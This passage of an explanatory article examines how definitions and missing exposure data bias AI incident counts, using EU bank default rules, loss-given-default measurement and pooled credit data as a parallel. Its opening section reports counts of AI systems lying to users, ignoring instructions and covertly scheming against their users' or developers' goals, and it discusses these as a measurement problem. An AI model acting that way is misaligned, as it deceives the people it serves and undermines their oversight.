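# How definitions and missing denominators bias AI harm rates, compared with the measurement of loan losses

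## What a harm rate measures and what it needs

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, though the definition varies across databases, laws and company policies. Volunteers, researchers and governments keep public lists of incidents, and these lists are growing. Reports in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media stories, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches the social network X for cases where AI systems lie to users or ignore instructions. It logged more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026).

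Suppose a list of this kind doubles in a year. What has doubled? One possibility is that people used AI twice as much, at the same risk per use. Another is that just as much went wrong as before, but twice as much of it reached the list. Or each use really did become twice as likely to do harm. The length of the list is a product of all three:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful events per use × reporting probability

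Reporting probability here means the chance that an event that happened appears in the database. Suppose AI is used 10 million times in a year, with one harmful event per 10,000 uses and a reporting probability of 10%. Then 1,000 harmful events occur, and 100 of them appear in the database. If 200 appear the next year, the number of uses could have doubled to 20 million, the reporting probability could have doubled to 20%, or the risk could have doubled to two harmful events per 10,000 uses. The count would also double if the number of uses rose to 40 million while the risk per use halved.

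Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the same three factors and argue that raw counts from any source mix them. The observatory's staff warn that their own count depends on how widely people use AI tools and how willing users are to post about problems, according to a Ukrainian news item, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

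Sometimes a rough check on one of the factors is possible. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the paper behind the observatory, analysed 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 incidents of scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share) or related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If incidents had risen only because people were discussing scheming more, the two should have grown at about the same pace, but incidents rose nearly threefold relative to posts. This is some evidence against increased reporting as the explanation. It is of little help in judging whether increased use explains the rise, because the number of posts about scheming does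 not show how many more tasks people gave AI agents in March than in October.

The researchers found their transcripts by searching for AI-related and scheming-related terms, so the 183,420 posts are ones that already looked suspicious, and ordinary conversations are missing. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this is not the share of AI conversations that involve scheming.

Reporting can also change much faster than use or risk. After an OpenAI security test put another AI company's systems at risk in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In late September, the number of known incidents with AI agents grew far more than the danger from them. The count rose from "dozens" to at least tens of thousands within days, most with no known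 real-world harm, according to an Axios report relayed by Marcus (2026) in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*.

### The vocabulary, and two identities

A harm rate is the number of observed harms (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for those harms to occur (the denominator, also called exposure). Depending on the system, exposure might be measured in conversations, decisions or miles. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) identifies the denominator as the missing part.

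Banks have parallel terms for loans that go bad. The table's examples use two invented cases. In the first, an AI service handles 1,000,000 customer requests in a year, and 40 incidents cost its customers a total of $200,000. In the second, a lender starts the year with 1,000 sound loans of $10,000 each. Twenty borrowers default. Ten of them recover at no cost to the lender, and the other ten cost it $5,000 each.

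| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm rate | Harm divided by exposure | $200,000 over 1,000,000 requests: $0.20 per request |
| Average severity | Harm divided by the number of recorded incidents | $200,000 over 40 incidents: $5,000 |
| Default | The point at which a lender classes a borrower as having failed to pay, under a stated definition | A borrower falls three months behind |
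| Default rate | Defaults in a period divided by the loans that were not in default at its start | 20 of 1,000 loans: 2% |
| Loss given default (LGD) | The share of the amount owed at default that the lender finally loses | $50,000 of $200,000: 25% |
| Expected loss | Probability of default times loss given default, as a share of the amount owed | 2% of 25%: 0.5% |
| Cure | A default after which the borrower returns to normal payment, usually with little or no loss to the lender | The borrower catches up and carries on paying |

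The probability of default (PD) is a forecast of the default rate. In EU law it covers one year, according to *Probability of Default (PD)*, an entry on the website of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator.

Two identities connect these quantities:

expected loss = default rate × loss given default

harm per use = incidents per use × average severity

For the lender, 2% times 25% gives 0.5% of the amount owed, or $50,000 on a $10 million book. For the AI service, 40 incidents per million requests times $5,000 gives $0.20 per request. Nothing here is specific to banking or to AI. The number of failures sits on top of one fraction and underneath the other, so it cancels, leaving total loss over total amount owed, or total harm over total use. (Loans of unequal size need a little more care. If the big loans default more often than the small ones, a default rate that counts every loan equally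 will come out too low for this purpose.)

Because the number of defaults cancels out, a lender can change its definition of default without changing its expected loss. Suppose it adopts a stricter definition, under which the ten borrowers who recovered never count as defaulters. It now has ten defaults instead of 20, so the default rate halves to 1%, loss given default doubles to 50%, and expected loss stays at 0.5%. The lender's losses are the same, but anybody who looked only at loss given default would think its bad loans had become twice as bad. Open Risk Manual's *Loss Given Default* lists this among the measure's known difficulties, because the definition of default can substantially change the share of defaulters who recover, and the estimate of loss changes with it.

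Expected loss is miscalculated when the default rate and the loss given default come from different definitions of default. Multiplying the 2% default rate from the broad definition by the 50% loss given default from the strict one gives an expected loss of 1%, twice the correct figure of 0.5%. The opposite mismatch, 1% times 25%, gives half the correct figure. Pooling, which means combining records from several lenders, developers or databases into one figure, can easily cause this error whenever the contributors define failure differently.

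Unlike the invented cures, real ones can cost the bank money. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes technical rules for banks in the EU, considers it imprudent to assume that they don't. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank treats the full outstanding amount as repaid on the day the loan returns to normal, then discounts that sum back to the day of default. At a discount rate of 7%, a $10,000 loan that cures after a year without payments is worth about $9,350, a loss of 6.5%. A definition that leaves out cures therefore also leaves out a little of the loss, so expected loss stays only approximately the same.

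Average severity is harder to calculate for AI harms than for loan losses, which are measured in money. AI harms include deaths, leaked data, lost wages and wasted time, so someone must choose a common unit before averaging them. A plain count of incidents avoids this choice by treating all incidents as equally severe.

### Three denominators in one hospital

A rate needs a denominator, but there can be more than one plausible choice. Santoro's hardest case is healthcare, where AI systems already influence diagnosis, triage and treatment. He finds three plausible denominators there.

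The finest-grained unit is the model output, meaning every prediction, risk score or warning flag the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of these, mostly in the background, and current health IT systems don't keep the records needed to trace a patient's outcome to a particular output. The AI-assisted decision is coarser and covers each documented occasion on which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. Most electronic health records don't flag such decisions today, though better logging could fix that. The patient encounter is the coarsest unit and the easiest to approximate from existing data. It includes every encounter in which an AI system was active in any capacity, so one where the software did something trivial counts as much as one where it drove the main clinical judgement.

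Here are two invented hospitals with the same numbers of patients and decisions. Hospital B's software runs three times as many background checks.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed patients | 30 | 45 |
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 outputs | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Harms per 100,000 decisions | 100 | 150 |
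| Harms per 100,000 encounters | 300 | 450 |

Hospital A's 30 harms give rates that differ by a factor of 200, depending on the denominator. This would not be a problem if everyone labelled their units. The comparison between hospitals is more worrying because the ranking changes with the unit. B looks twice as safe as A per output but 50% more dangerous per decision or per encounter. A software vendor could also lower the per-output rate by having the system generate more outputs that nobody reads.

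Santoro thinks each denominator implies a different theory of where responsibility lies. Roughly, a rate per output places it on the model, a rate per decision on the model together with the clinician who uses it, and a rate per encounter on the hospital that installed it. The encounter seems the natural unit for a patient choosing a hospital, while outputs may be fine for an engineer comparing two versions of a model that run equally often.

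Whichever unit a hospital picks, the harm rate has two limits. First, patients also come to harm without AI, so even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision can't show that the AI caused them without a comparison with unassisted care. Second, one overall rate can hide large differences between groups, which is why Santoro wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. Hospital A's rate of 100 per 100,000 decisions could come from 12 harms in 24,000 decisions about one group of patients and 18 harms in 6,000 decisions about another, in which case the second group would face six times the risk of the first.

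Outside medicine, it is hard even to decide what the denominator should be. For deepfakes, it might be the synthetic files people generate, the people who see them, or the settings in which one could do damage, and Santoro points out that no registry of generative AI use exists to supply any of these counts. In hiring, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but a harm rate needs the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, which nobody has. People then use whatever total is available. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs its own monitor of AI incidents in the news, notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is a real rate, and it reverses the trend, but its denominator measures how much journalists write about AI, so a burst of product launches would lower the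 rate even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

### Inconsistent definitions and failures-only records

Two different faults can spoil a harm rate, and they need different repairs.

One source of bias is inconsistent definitions of failure. Two lenders, or two AI developers, can experience identical events but record different numbers of failures because their definitions differ. This distorts frequency and average severity in opposite directions, as the cure example showed. The distortion can often be corrected. A lender that still has the payment history of every loan can apply the other lender's definition to its own loans and recount.

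The other fault is a record that contains only failures. Suppose that the AI service with 40 incidents and $200,000 of harm has only its ten costliest incidents, at $15,000 each, recorded in a public database. Average severity in the database is $15,000, three times the true figure, and the number of incidents is a quarter of the true one. These errors don't cancel, because the database omits the $50,000 of harm from the other 30 incidents. Someone who also knew about the million requests would calculate $0.15 of harm per request instead of $0.20, and without that number they couldn't calculate a rate at all. Changing the definition wouldn't recover the missing incidents or requests.

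A bank records every loan, including those that never default, and the EBA's rules for the default rate depend on that record. The denominator is the number of borrowers who owed the bank something and were not in default at the start of the year. The numerator is the number of those borrowers who defaulted at least once during the year. Borrowers stay in the denominator even if they repay early or the bank sells or writes off their loans. The bank may remove a borrower only if it entered a default in error or assigned the borrower to the wrong rating model, and it must document the removals.

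An incident database has no such ledger. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and its entry in the database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it has to survive. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If 70% of the events reaching each filter passed it (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), about 12% of all events would be entered. The database doesn't record uses of AI in which nothing went wrong, so exposure data has to come from another source. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either does not exist or is not public. Automated vehicles are the main exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

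## The European definition of default: how moving the line changes average losses

Until 2021, banks in the EU could apply the same law and still disagree widely about which borrowers had defaulted. Under Article 178 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), a borrower defaults by meeting either of two tests. A borrower meets the past-due test by falling more than 90 days behind on a material debt to the bank. A borrower meets the unlikely-to-pay test once the bank thinks it won't get its money back in full without a step such as selling the collateral.

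Neither test requires a loss. Default describes the borrower's ability to pay, not the bank's loss, according to the EBA's final report, *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default under Article 178* (2016). A homeowner who stops paying the mortgage on a house worth twice the loan is in default, even though the bank will probably recover everything.

### Where the line runs

That report led to the EBA's *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default under Article 178* (2017), which took effect in January 2021 and set out the details of both tests.

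Small arrears don't count towards the 90 days. National regulators set a materiality threshold with two parts, an amount in euros and a percentage of what the borrower owes. The EBA recommends 1% for the percentage, which is €2,000 on a debt of €200,000. Banks also exclude "technical" cases, in which the borrower looks late only because of a fault in the bank's data or in the payment system.

The unlikely-to-pay test leaves more to judgement, but the guidelines tie parts of it to numbers. A loan counts as a default if the bank sells it because the borrower's credit has worsened and loses more than 5% of the outstanding amount, though a bank may set a lower cut-off. If a bank eases the terms for a borrower in difficulty, it compares the present value of the payments before and after the change, discounting both at the loan's original interest rate. If the value falls by more than 1%, the loan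 counts as a default.

If a loan's remaining payments are worth €10,000 at an interest rate of 5%, delaying them all by two months without extra interest lowers their value by about 0.8%, so the borrower stays out of default on this test. A one-year delay lowers it by 4.8%, which is a default. Even if the drop is below 1%, the bank has to look for other warning signs, such as a large lump sum at the end of the new schedule.

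A bank must continue to treat a borrower as in default for at least three months after the last sign of default has gone. For restructured loans, this probation period lasts at least a year, during which the borrower must pay off an amount equal to the old arrears.

Probation changes how many defaults a bank records. Suppose a borrower defaults in September, catches up on payments at the end of November and goes bankrupt in early February, and the bank loses 40% of the debt. Without a probation period, the bank records two defaults, one with no loss and one with a loss of 40%, so the average loss is 20%. With three months' probation, the borrower is still in default in February, so the bank records a single default with a loss of 40%.

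Researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Addressing probationary period within a competing risks survival model*, a paper on mortgage losses in the *Journal of Credit Risk*, criticises earlier studies for defining "cure" unclearly. In its own model, borrowers cure only after showing for a set number of consecutive months that they can pay.

### How the banks differed

An EU directive introduced the definition of default in 2006 but left much of the detail open. Banks filled the gaps with their own rules, based on their experience and the kinds of loans they made, as the EBA explained in its final report.

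In the EBA's *Results from the data collection exercise on the proposed regulatory changes* (2016), 72 banks described how they defined default. Of these, 54% had a single definition, while 8% had more than six. Banks also differed on whether easing the terms for a struggling borrower counted as a default. It always did at 22% of banks, while 47% counted it only if the borrower would probably end up owing less, and 15% didn't treat it as a sign of default at all. About 28% had no probation period before a borrower could leave default status.

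Even a bookkeeping choice can decide whether a borrower defaults. About half the banks put each payment towards the oldest unpaid instalment, and 21% put it towards the newest. Suppose a borrower misses January's instalment and pays on time every month after that. A bank that settles the oldest instalment first uses February's payment for January, March's for February and so on, so the borrower is never more than about a month behind. A bank that settles the newest first leaves January's instalment unpaid, so in April the borrower passes 90 days past due and, if the instalment is above the materiality threshold, defaults.

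For loans to individuals and small businesses, EU law also lets a bank choose whether a default applies to one loan or to everything the borrower owes it. Almost half the banks applied default to the whole borrower, around 30% applied it to the individual loan, and the rest did both. Suppose somebody owes €2,000 on a credit card and €150,000 on a mortgage, and stops paying the card but keeps paying the mortgage. The bank eventually loses €1,600 on the card. Loss given default is 80% if only the card is in default, but about 1% (€1,600 out of €152,000) if the whole debt is.

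### Two lenders with the same losses

Differences like these distort results most when someone pools data from different lenders. Suppose two lenders each have 10,000 identical loans of €100. At each lender, 100 borrowers fall behind and recover at no cost to the lender, and another 100 cost it 40% of what they owe. Lender A counts all 200 as defaults, while Lender B uses a narrower definition and counts only the 100 that caused losses.

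| | Lender A | Lender B | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Recorded defaults | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Amount owed on defaults | €20,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| Loss | €4,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 |
| Default rate | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss given default | 20% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Expected loss | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The pooled column is correct on its own, since 1.5% × 26.7% gives the right loss rate of 0.4%. But a lender that multiplies the pooled loss given default by its own default rate gets the wrong answer. Lender A gets 2% × 26.7% = 0.53%, which is a third too high, and Lender B gets 1% × 26.7% = 0.27%, which is a third too low. If they used these figures to set interest rates, A would overcharge its borrowers and B would undercharge its own, even though both groups are equally risky.

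The pooled average also depends on the mix of lenders. It would be 22.9% with three lenders like A and one like B, and 32% with one like A and three like B. The average could therefore rise or fall by several points when a new lender joins, even if no loan performs differently. Average severity in an AI incident database could shift in the same way when developers with different reporting thresholds contribute to it.

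### When expected loss stays the same

The two lenders get the same expected loss in this example because the events that B leaves out carry no loss, and because each lender multiplies its default rate by its loss given default, using its own definition of default for both.

Supervisors require banks to define default consistently. CBUAE's *Data Collection*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires the same definition for estimating the probability of default and loss given default. A bank that includes restructured loans in its estimate of loss given default must also include them in its estimate of the probability of default.

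The zero-loss condition is harder to guarantee. A lender's true loss is the loss on recorded defaults plus the loss on the events it left out, and multiplying default rate by loss given default captures only the recorded part. The shortfall is:

missing loss = omitted events as a share of all loans × average loss on those events

Suppose instead that each lender loses 5% on each of the 100 borrowers who recovered. Lender A's losses rise to €4,500, its loss given default to 22.5% and its expected loss to 0.45%. Lender B has also lost €4,500, but its default records still contain only €4,000, so it calculates an expected loss of 0.40%. The missing 0.05% (a 5% loss on 1% of loans) is a ninth of B's true losses. B has used one definition throughout, so checking its default rate against its loss given default would not reveal the missing losses.

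Under EU rules, B could have sold those 100 loans for 5% less than the borrowers owed without having to record the sales as defaults, because only a loss above 5% counts. For restructured loans the limit is 1%, which the EBA set mainly to allow for small changes in value from discounting and rounding. If each of B's omitted cases had lost 1%, the missing loss would have been only 0.01% of the total amount owed.

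### What happened in the EBA's impact study

The EBA also asked banks to estimate how a common definition would change their figures. The 64 banks that provided numbers held 44% of the EU's credit risk-weighted assets. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, scaled up or down for risk, and they determine how much capital the bank needs.) The most informative results are from 41 banks that use their own risk models. These banks sampled their loans and estimated how default rates, cures and recoveries would change under each proposed rule.

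One proposal narrowed the reasons a bank could give for dismissing a default as technical, so more late payments would count as defaults. Among small-business loans in the retail category, this raised the default rate by 8.1% and the share of defaults that cured by 12.7%. Loss given default fell by 5.5%, and expected loss rose by only 1.2%. The change is similar to lender B adopting lender A's definition.

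All the proposals together gave a messier result:

| Type of loan | Default rate | Loss given default | Expected loss | Risk-weighted assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and medium-sized companies | +10.4% | +2.9% | +6.2% | −1.1% |
| Small businesses, retail | +13.9% | −0.3% | +9.3% | +4.0% |
| Individuals, other retail | +40.1% | −2.6% | +11.2% | +3.7% |
| Revolving credit, such as cards | −17.3% | +18.1% | −4.4% | +0.8% |
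| Mortgages, small businesses | +33.9% | +5.1% | +19.1% | +5.8% |
| Mortgages, individuals | +23.2% | +6.9% | +17.1% | +10.9% |

The figures are relative changes, so +10.4% means that a default rate of 2% would rise to about 2.2%. Because they are weighted averages over different banks, the columns don't multiply out exactly.

For revolving credit, fewer events counted as defaults, the average loss per default rose, and expected loss hardly changed, as the two-lender example would suggest. But these estimates are the least reliable in the table because they came from only five to 11 banks, depending on the proposal.

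Mortgages are more puzzling. Default rates, loss given default and expected loss all rose, although the borrowers had paid exactly what they had paid before. One explanation is that the old definitions left out events that did cost money, as in the version of the example with 5% losses. Another is that the study used a shortcut for loss given default:

loss given default = cure rate × 1% + (1 − cure rate) × (1 − recovery rate)

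This formula assigns a 1% loss to each default that cures and the bank's usual unrecovered share to each one that doesn't. If half of a lender's defaults cure and it recovers 60% on the rest, loss given default is 20.5%. If a longer probation period then disqualifies some of the cures and the cure rate drops to 45%, loss given default rises to 22.5%, unless the bank also raises its estimate of the recovery rate. The increase occurs even if the borrowers whose cures were disqualified eventually paid in full.

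The mortgage figures show signs of this. The proposed one-year probation period for restructured loans, taken alone, raised the default rate on individuals' mortgages by only about 1%, but it raised loss given default by 9% and expected loss by 10%. A rule about when a default ends can't by itself make borrowers pay less, so at least some of the increase in expected loss probably comes from the shortcut. The EBA warned that banks had used their own judgement in choosing samples and making estimates, and asked readers to treat the results as indicative only.

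The effect on capital was modest. The ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.16 percentage points for banks using their own models and 0.06 points for those using the regulators' standard risk weights. In response to a separate question, most banks said they expected each proposal to have a negligible effect on their capital. The EBA pointed out that this could be because a higher probability of default and a lower loss given default offset each other.

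The final rules also differ somewhat from those the banks tested. For example, the study used a 2.5% arrears threshold for companies, and the EBA later recommended 1%.

### Capital for a very bad year

Expected loss is an average over good and bad years. Banks also need capital to survive years far worse than average, and the amount the rules require does depend on the definition of default. Jiří Witzany raised this objection in *Basle II Capital Requirement Sensitivity to the Definition of Default* (2009), pointing out that changing the definition can significantly alter a bank's required capital even when its actual losses stay the same.

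The requirement comes from a formula in the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank capital. Without the adjustments that apply to some types of loan, it is:

capital = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)) − PD]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The correlation ρ measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together.

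The model behind the formula gives every borrower a score for the year. Part of the score depends on the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and the rest depends on the borrower's own luck. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a certain line. The bank's PD sets that line, so if 2% of borrowers default in the long run, the line is where 2% of scores fall below it.

The formula then assumes an economy so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse (3.09 standard deviations below average) and calculates how many borrowers would fall below the line. It multiplies the result by loss given default to get the loss, then subtracts expected loss, which the bank is supposed to cover in other ways.

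With ρ at 0.15, the two lenders from the earlier example (with cures that cost nothing) get these results:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of default | 2% | 1% |
| Default line, in standard deviations | −2.05 | −2.33 |
| How bad a borrower's own luck must be to default in the bad year | −0.93 | −1.23 |
| Default rate in the bad year | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Loss given default | 20% | 40% |
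| Loss in the bad year | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Expected loss | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Capital | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Lender B needs 28% more capital than lender A, for identical loans with identical losses.

This happens because the formula raises the default rate in the bad year but leaves loss given default unchanged. Lender A's default rate rises 8.8-fold and lender B's rises 11-fold, since rarer events increase by a larger factor in this model. Keeping lender A's loss given default at 20% also implicitly assumes that half of its defaulters will still recover at no cost to the lender in the worst year in a thousand.

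Which lender has the right amount of capital depends on how many defaults cure in a crisis. Suppose borrowers who fall just below A's line cure, while those who fall below B's lower line cause losses. In the bad year, 17.6% of borrowers would cross A's line and 11.0% would cross B's, so only about 37% of A's defaults would cure. A's loss given default would be 25%, its loss would match B's at 4.4%, and its 3.1% capital would be too little. If cures were instead unrelated to the economy, half of A's defaults would still cure in the bad year. Losses would be 3.5%, and B would hold more capital than it needed. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because catching up on missed payments is harder in a recession.

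Regulators partly remedy this by calling for a conservative "downturn" estimate of loss given default in the formula, according to Open Risk Manual. If lender A used the 25% it would face in the bad year, its capital would rise to 3.9%, nearly the same as B's.

The EBA guidelines also limit banks' ability to gain by broadening their definition of default. A bank may use a lower materiality threshold than its regulator's, and so count more defaults, only if it can show that this won't cause too many quick cures or reduce its capital requirement.

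The impact study contains some evidence of the effect Witzany described. When the EBA tested the narrower definition of technical defaults, expected loss on small-business retail loans rose by 1.2%, but risk-weighted assets for the loans not in default fell by 1.6%. Under another proposal, banks would treat more write-downs as defaults. For loans to small and medium-sized companies, this raised expected loss by 4.1% and lowered risk-weighted assets by 0.6%. In both cases banks added defaults that were milder than average, so they would have needed slightly less capital.

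### Repairing old and outside data

Banks have to keep updating their definition of default because the rules still change. In May 2026, the EBA (2026) amended its guidelines for factoring deals in which a company sells its unpaid invoices to a bank and the bank can't reclaim the money from the seller if the customer fails to pay. The EBA kept the 1% limit for restructured loans. The amended guidelines apply from 19 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026).

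A customer with many invoices may always be a little late on some of them, so the total overdue can stay above the materiality threshold for months even though the customer eventually pays every invoice. The old guidelines exempted such a customer from default only if no invoice was more than 30 days late, and the amendment raises that limit to 90 days. A customer who regularly pays 60 days late could therefore have been in default under the old rule but not under the new one. Default rates in factoring should fall and loss given default should rise, even if customers pay exactly as before.

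A change like this leaves a break in the bank's historical data. The EBA expects banks to keep a register of every version of their definition, so that an analyst can see which one was used to count a given year's defaults. In its guidelines on the 2016 definition, the EBA told banks that use their own models to re-label their old data under it where possible, check how much their estimates changed, and add a margin of conservatism for any remaining distortions.

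To re-label its old loans under lender A's definition, lender B would search its payment records for borrowers who had fallen behind and recovered. It would find the 100 missing defaults, so its default rate would rise from 1% to 2% and its average loss per default would fall from 40% to 20%. This method works well for the past-due test if the bank stored the dates and amounts of payments. The unlikely-to-pay test is harder to apply to old loans, because the bank may never have recorded its view of a borrower's prospects at the time, and staff judging those prospects now would know how the loan turned out.

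A bank can also apply both definitions to the same loans for a while and compare the results. The guidelines don't require this, but in September 2016 the EBA urged banks to start using the new definition before the 2021 deadline, to build up consistent data. If lender B applied both definitions for a year, it would find twice as many defaults under the broader one. It could then double its old default rates and halve its old loss given default.

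That conversion might not hold in other years. In the Basel calculation, A's definition covers twice as many borrowers as B's in an average year but only 1.6 times as many in the terrible one. If real borrowers behave similarly, a factor measured in a calm year would add too many harmless defaults to the records of a recession.

Data from outside the bank needs the same treatment, but the bank usually has less information about it. Under the EBA guidelines, a bank that wants to use another lender's data compares the two definitions item by item, including the rules for counting days past due, the thresholds and the criteria for ending a default. For each difference, the bank judges whether switching to its own definition would raise the default rate, lower it or have an unclear effect. Then it either adjusts the data or shows that the difference is negligible. If lender B wanted to use lender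 A's records, it would remove the 100 cures, leaving a default rate of 1% and a loss given default of 40%. It could do this only if A had recorded the outcome of each default, not just the 20% average.

Under the guidelines, banks should also compare the default rate in their own data with the rate in the outside data where they can. A difference can reveal a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Lender A's rate is 2% and lender B's is 1% only because they define default differently, but two lenders with the same definition and different borrowers could show the same gap.

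A bank adds a margin of conservatism for differences that it can neither adjust away nor dismiss as negligible. The margin should reflect the size of those differences and how they might affect the bank's estimates. Suppose lender B knows that it left out 100 events but doesn't know their losses, which it thinks were at most 5% each. It could raise its expected loss from 0.40% to 0.45%. If the events turn out to have caused no losses, the new estimate is an eighth too high.

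Overestimating is acceptable when the purpose is to keep a bank solvent, but it is a drawback when comparing lenders, because B would look riskier than A only because it is less sure of its records. A range of 0.40% to 0.45% would be more useful for a comparison.

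## Global Credit Data: pooled bank losses, cures and unfinished cases

A single bank rarely has enough company defaults to estimate loss given default well. Banks can get more cases by pooling their records, but an average of their averages is hard to interpret if they count defaults differently, as in the two-lender example. Global Credit Data, a non-profit association owned by more than 50 banks, has collected the payment records behind the averages since 2004, which avoids part of this problem. A bank has to contribute data to receive any.

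### Raw records and one formula

Members don't send in their own figures for loss given default. They send the amount each borrower owed at default, every payment since then, the costs of recovery, and details of the loan and its collateral. This comes to more than 120 pieces of information per borrower, according to the appendix to Global Credit Data's *LGD Report 2019* (2019). The consortium then applies one formula to all of them:

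loss given default = (amount owed at default + recovery costs − recoveries) ÷ amount owed at default

If a borrower owes €100,000, and the bank spends €5,000 on lawyers and collects €65,000, the loss is 40%. The consortium also discounts each payment back to the day of default, using three-month EURIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks. It counts any profit on a default as a loss of zero and caps losses at 150%. (A loss can exceed 100% if the bank recovers nothing and still has to pay its lawyers.)

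The raw records are important because banks can calculate a loss in several defensible ways. Suppose a borrower owes €100,000 at default, the bank lends it another €20,000 to keep it in business, and the bank eventually gets €80,000 back. The bank has lost €40,000, which is 40% of the amount owed at default but 33% of the €120,000 total. Global Credit Data's reports use the 33% version, while some members need the 40% version for their own models. A bank that received only a percentage couldn't convert one into the other. Members get the full records back, without the names of borrowers or lenders, so they can recalculate every loss under their own regulator's rules.

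A common formula can't correct for different definitions of default. The consortium admits only licensed banks that follow the Basel rules, which contain a shared definition, but EU banks also had a shared definition and once disagreed widely on its details. Lohmann and Ohliger (2021), in *Using accounting-based and loan-related information to estimate the cure probability*, used the consortium's records and warned that estimates could be distorted if members differ in how they prepare their data or handle defaulted companies.

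Other checks catch missing or inconsistent data. Software rejects a submission if the payments and balances don't add up, and a member of staff then looks for odd patterns. If a bank's records never mention a guarantor, for example, the consortium asks whether the bank really lends without guarantees. Members must report all their closed defaults, not only the flattering ones. They normally resubmit all their old data at least every three years to reflect changes in definitions.

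### What the pool has found

Global Credit Data's reports from 2018 to 2020 covered large companies, mostly those with sales above €50 million. The *LGD Report 2018* found an average loss of 25%, based on 9,631 borrowers and 55 lenders. The average was 24% in both the *LGD Report 2019*, which covered 10,737 borrowers, and the *LGD Report 2020*, which covered 11,527. Those two reports each drew on 58 lenders.

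Global Credit Data attributed the one-point fall in average loss between the 2018 and 2019 reports to a change in the mix of cases, not to banks getting better at recovering money. Most of the newly closed cases came from recent years, and a few from the downturn of 2001 and 2002 dropped out, so the bad years carried less weight. Losses differ a lot by year of default, averaging 35% for 2000 and 19% for 2005.

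This database contains only defaults, so it can't supply a default rate. The consortium has a separate pool for that purpose that also includes borrowers who keep paying. Global Credit Data's *PD and Default Rate Report 2026* (2026) gives a default rate of 0.77% for large companies between 2007 and 2024, based on 89,378 borrowers. If this is an annual rate, multiplying it by an average loss of 24% gives an expected loss of about 0.18% a year. This estimate is rough because the two pools cover different years and the average loss weights small and large borrowers equally.

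In the latest figures, from Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026*, banks recovered 75% on 187,969 defaulted loans and other credit facilities. This measures something different from the 25% loss in the 2018 report, even though the two add up to 100%. The 2026 figure covers companies of all sizes, including small ones, and does not account for the cost of waiting for the money.

Recovery rates also differ widely between borrowers. In the edition of Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026* for small and medium-sized companies, banks recovered 66% on defaults of up to €150,000 and 79% on larger ones. A bank that mainly makes small loans, such as to corner shops, would overestimate its recoveries if it used the overall average of 75%.

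### Two peaks and the mixture formula

Banks usually recover either most of the money owed on a defaulted loan or almost none of it, so relatively few of these loans have losses near the 24% average.

Galow, Georgescu and Ponte Marques, in *Loss-given-default and macroeconomic conditions*, studied 8,712 loans to large companies that 47 European banks had reported to the consortium. Loans not backed by real estate lost 25% on average, but the median loss was 4%, and a quarter of these loans lost 44% or more. Loans backed by real estate lost 18% on average, with a median of 2%.

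Some of the small losses are cures. Global Credit Data counts a default as a cure if it ends within a year and the bank has written nothing off, sold no collateral and called in no guarantee. Its charts show cures in a separate bar from other losses below 10%, because their loss before discounting is zero by definition. A bank with a different cure rate can then judge how well the average applies to it.

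Cures explain only part of the peak near zero, though. In Galow and colleagues' data, 20% of the loans without real-estate collateral cured, but at least half lost 4% or less. So at least 30% of these loans lost that little without curing, perhaps because the borrower repaid after more than a year or the bank sold other collateral.

The one-year limit also makes the number of cures depend on the rules for leaving default. In the EU, a restructured loan must now stay in default for at least a year. If the bank closes the case only after that year, the loan can't count as a cure under the consortium's definition, however well the borrower pays.

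The shortcut in the EBA's impact study, which assumed a 1% loss on cures, is a special case of a more general formula:

average LGD = cure share × loss on cures + (1 − cure share) × loss on the rest

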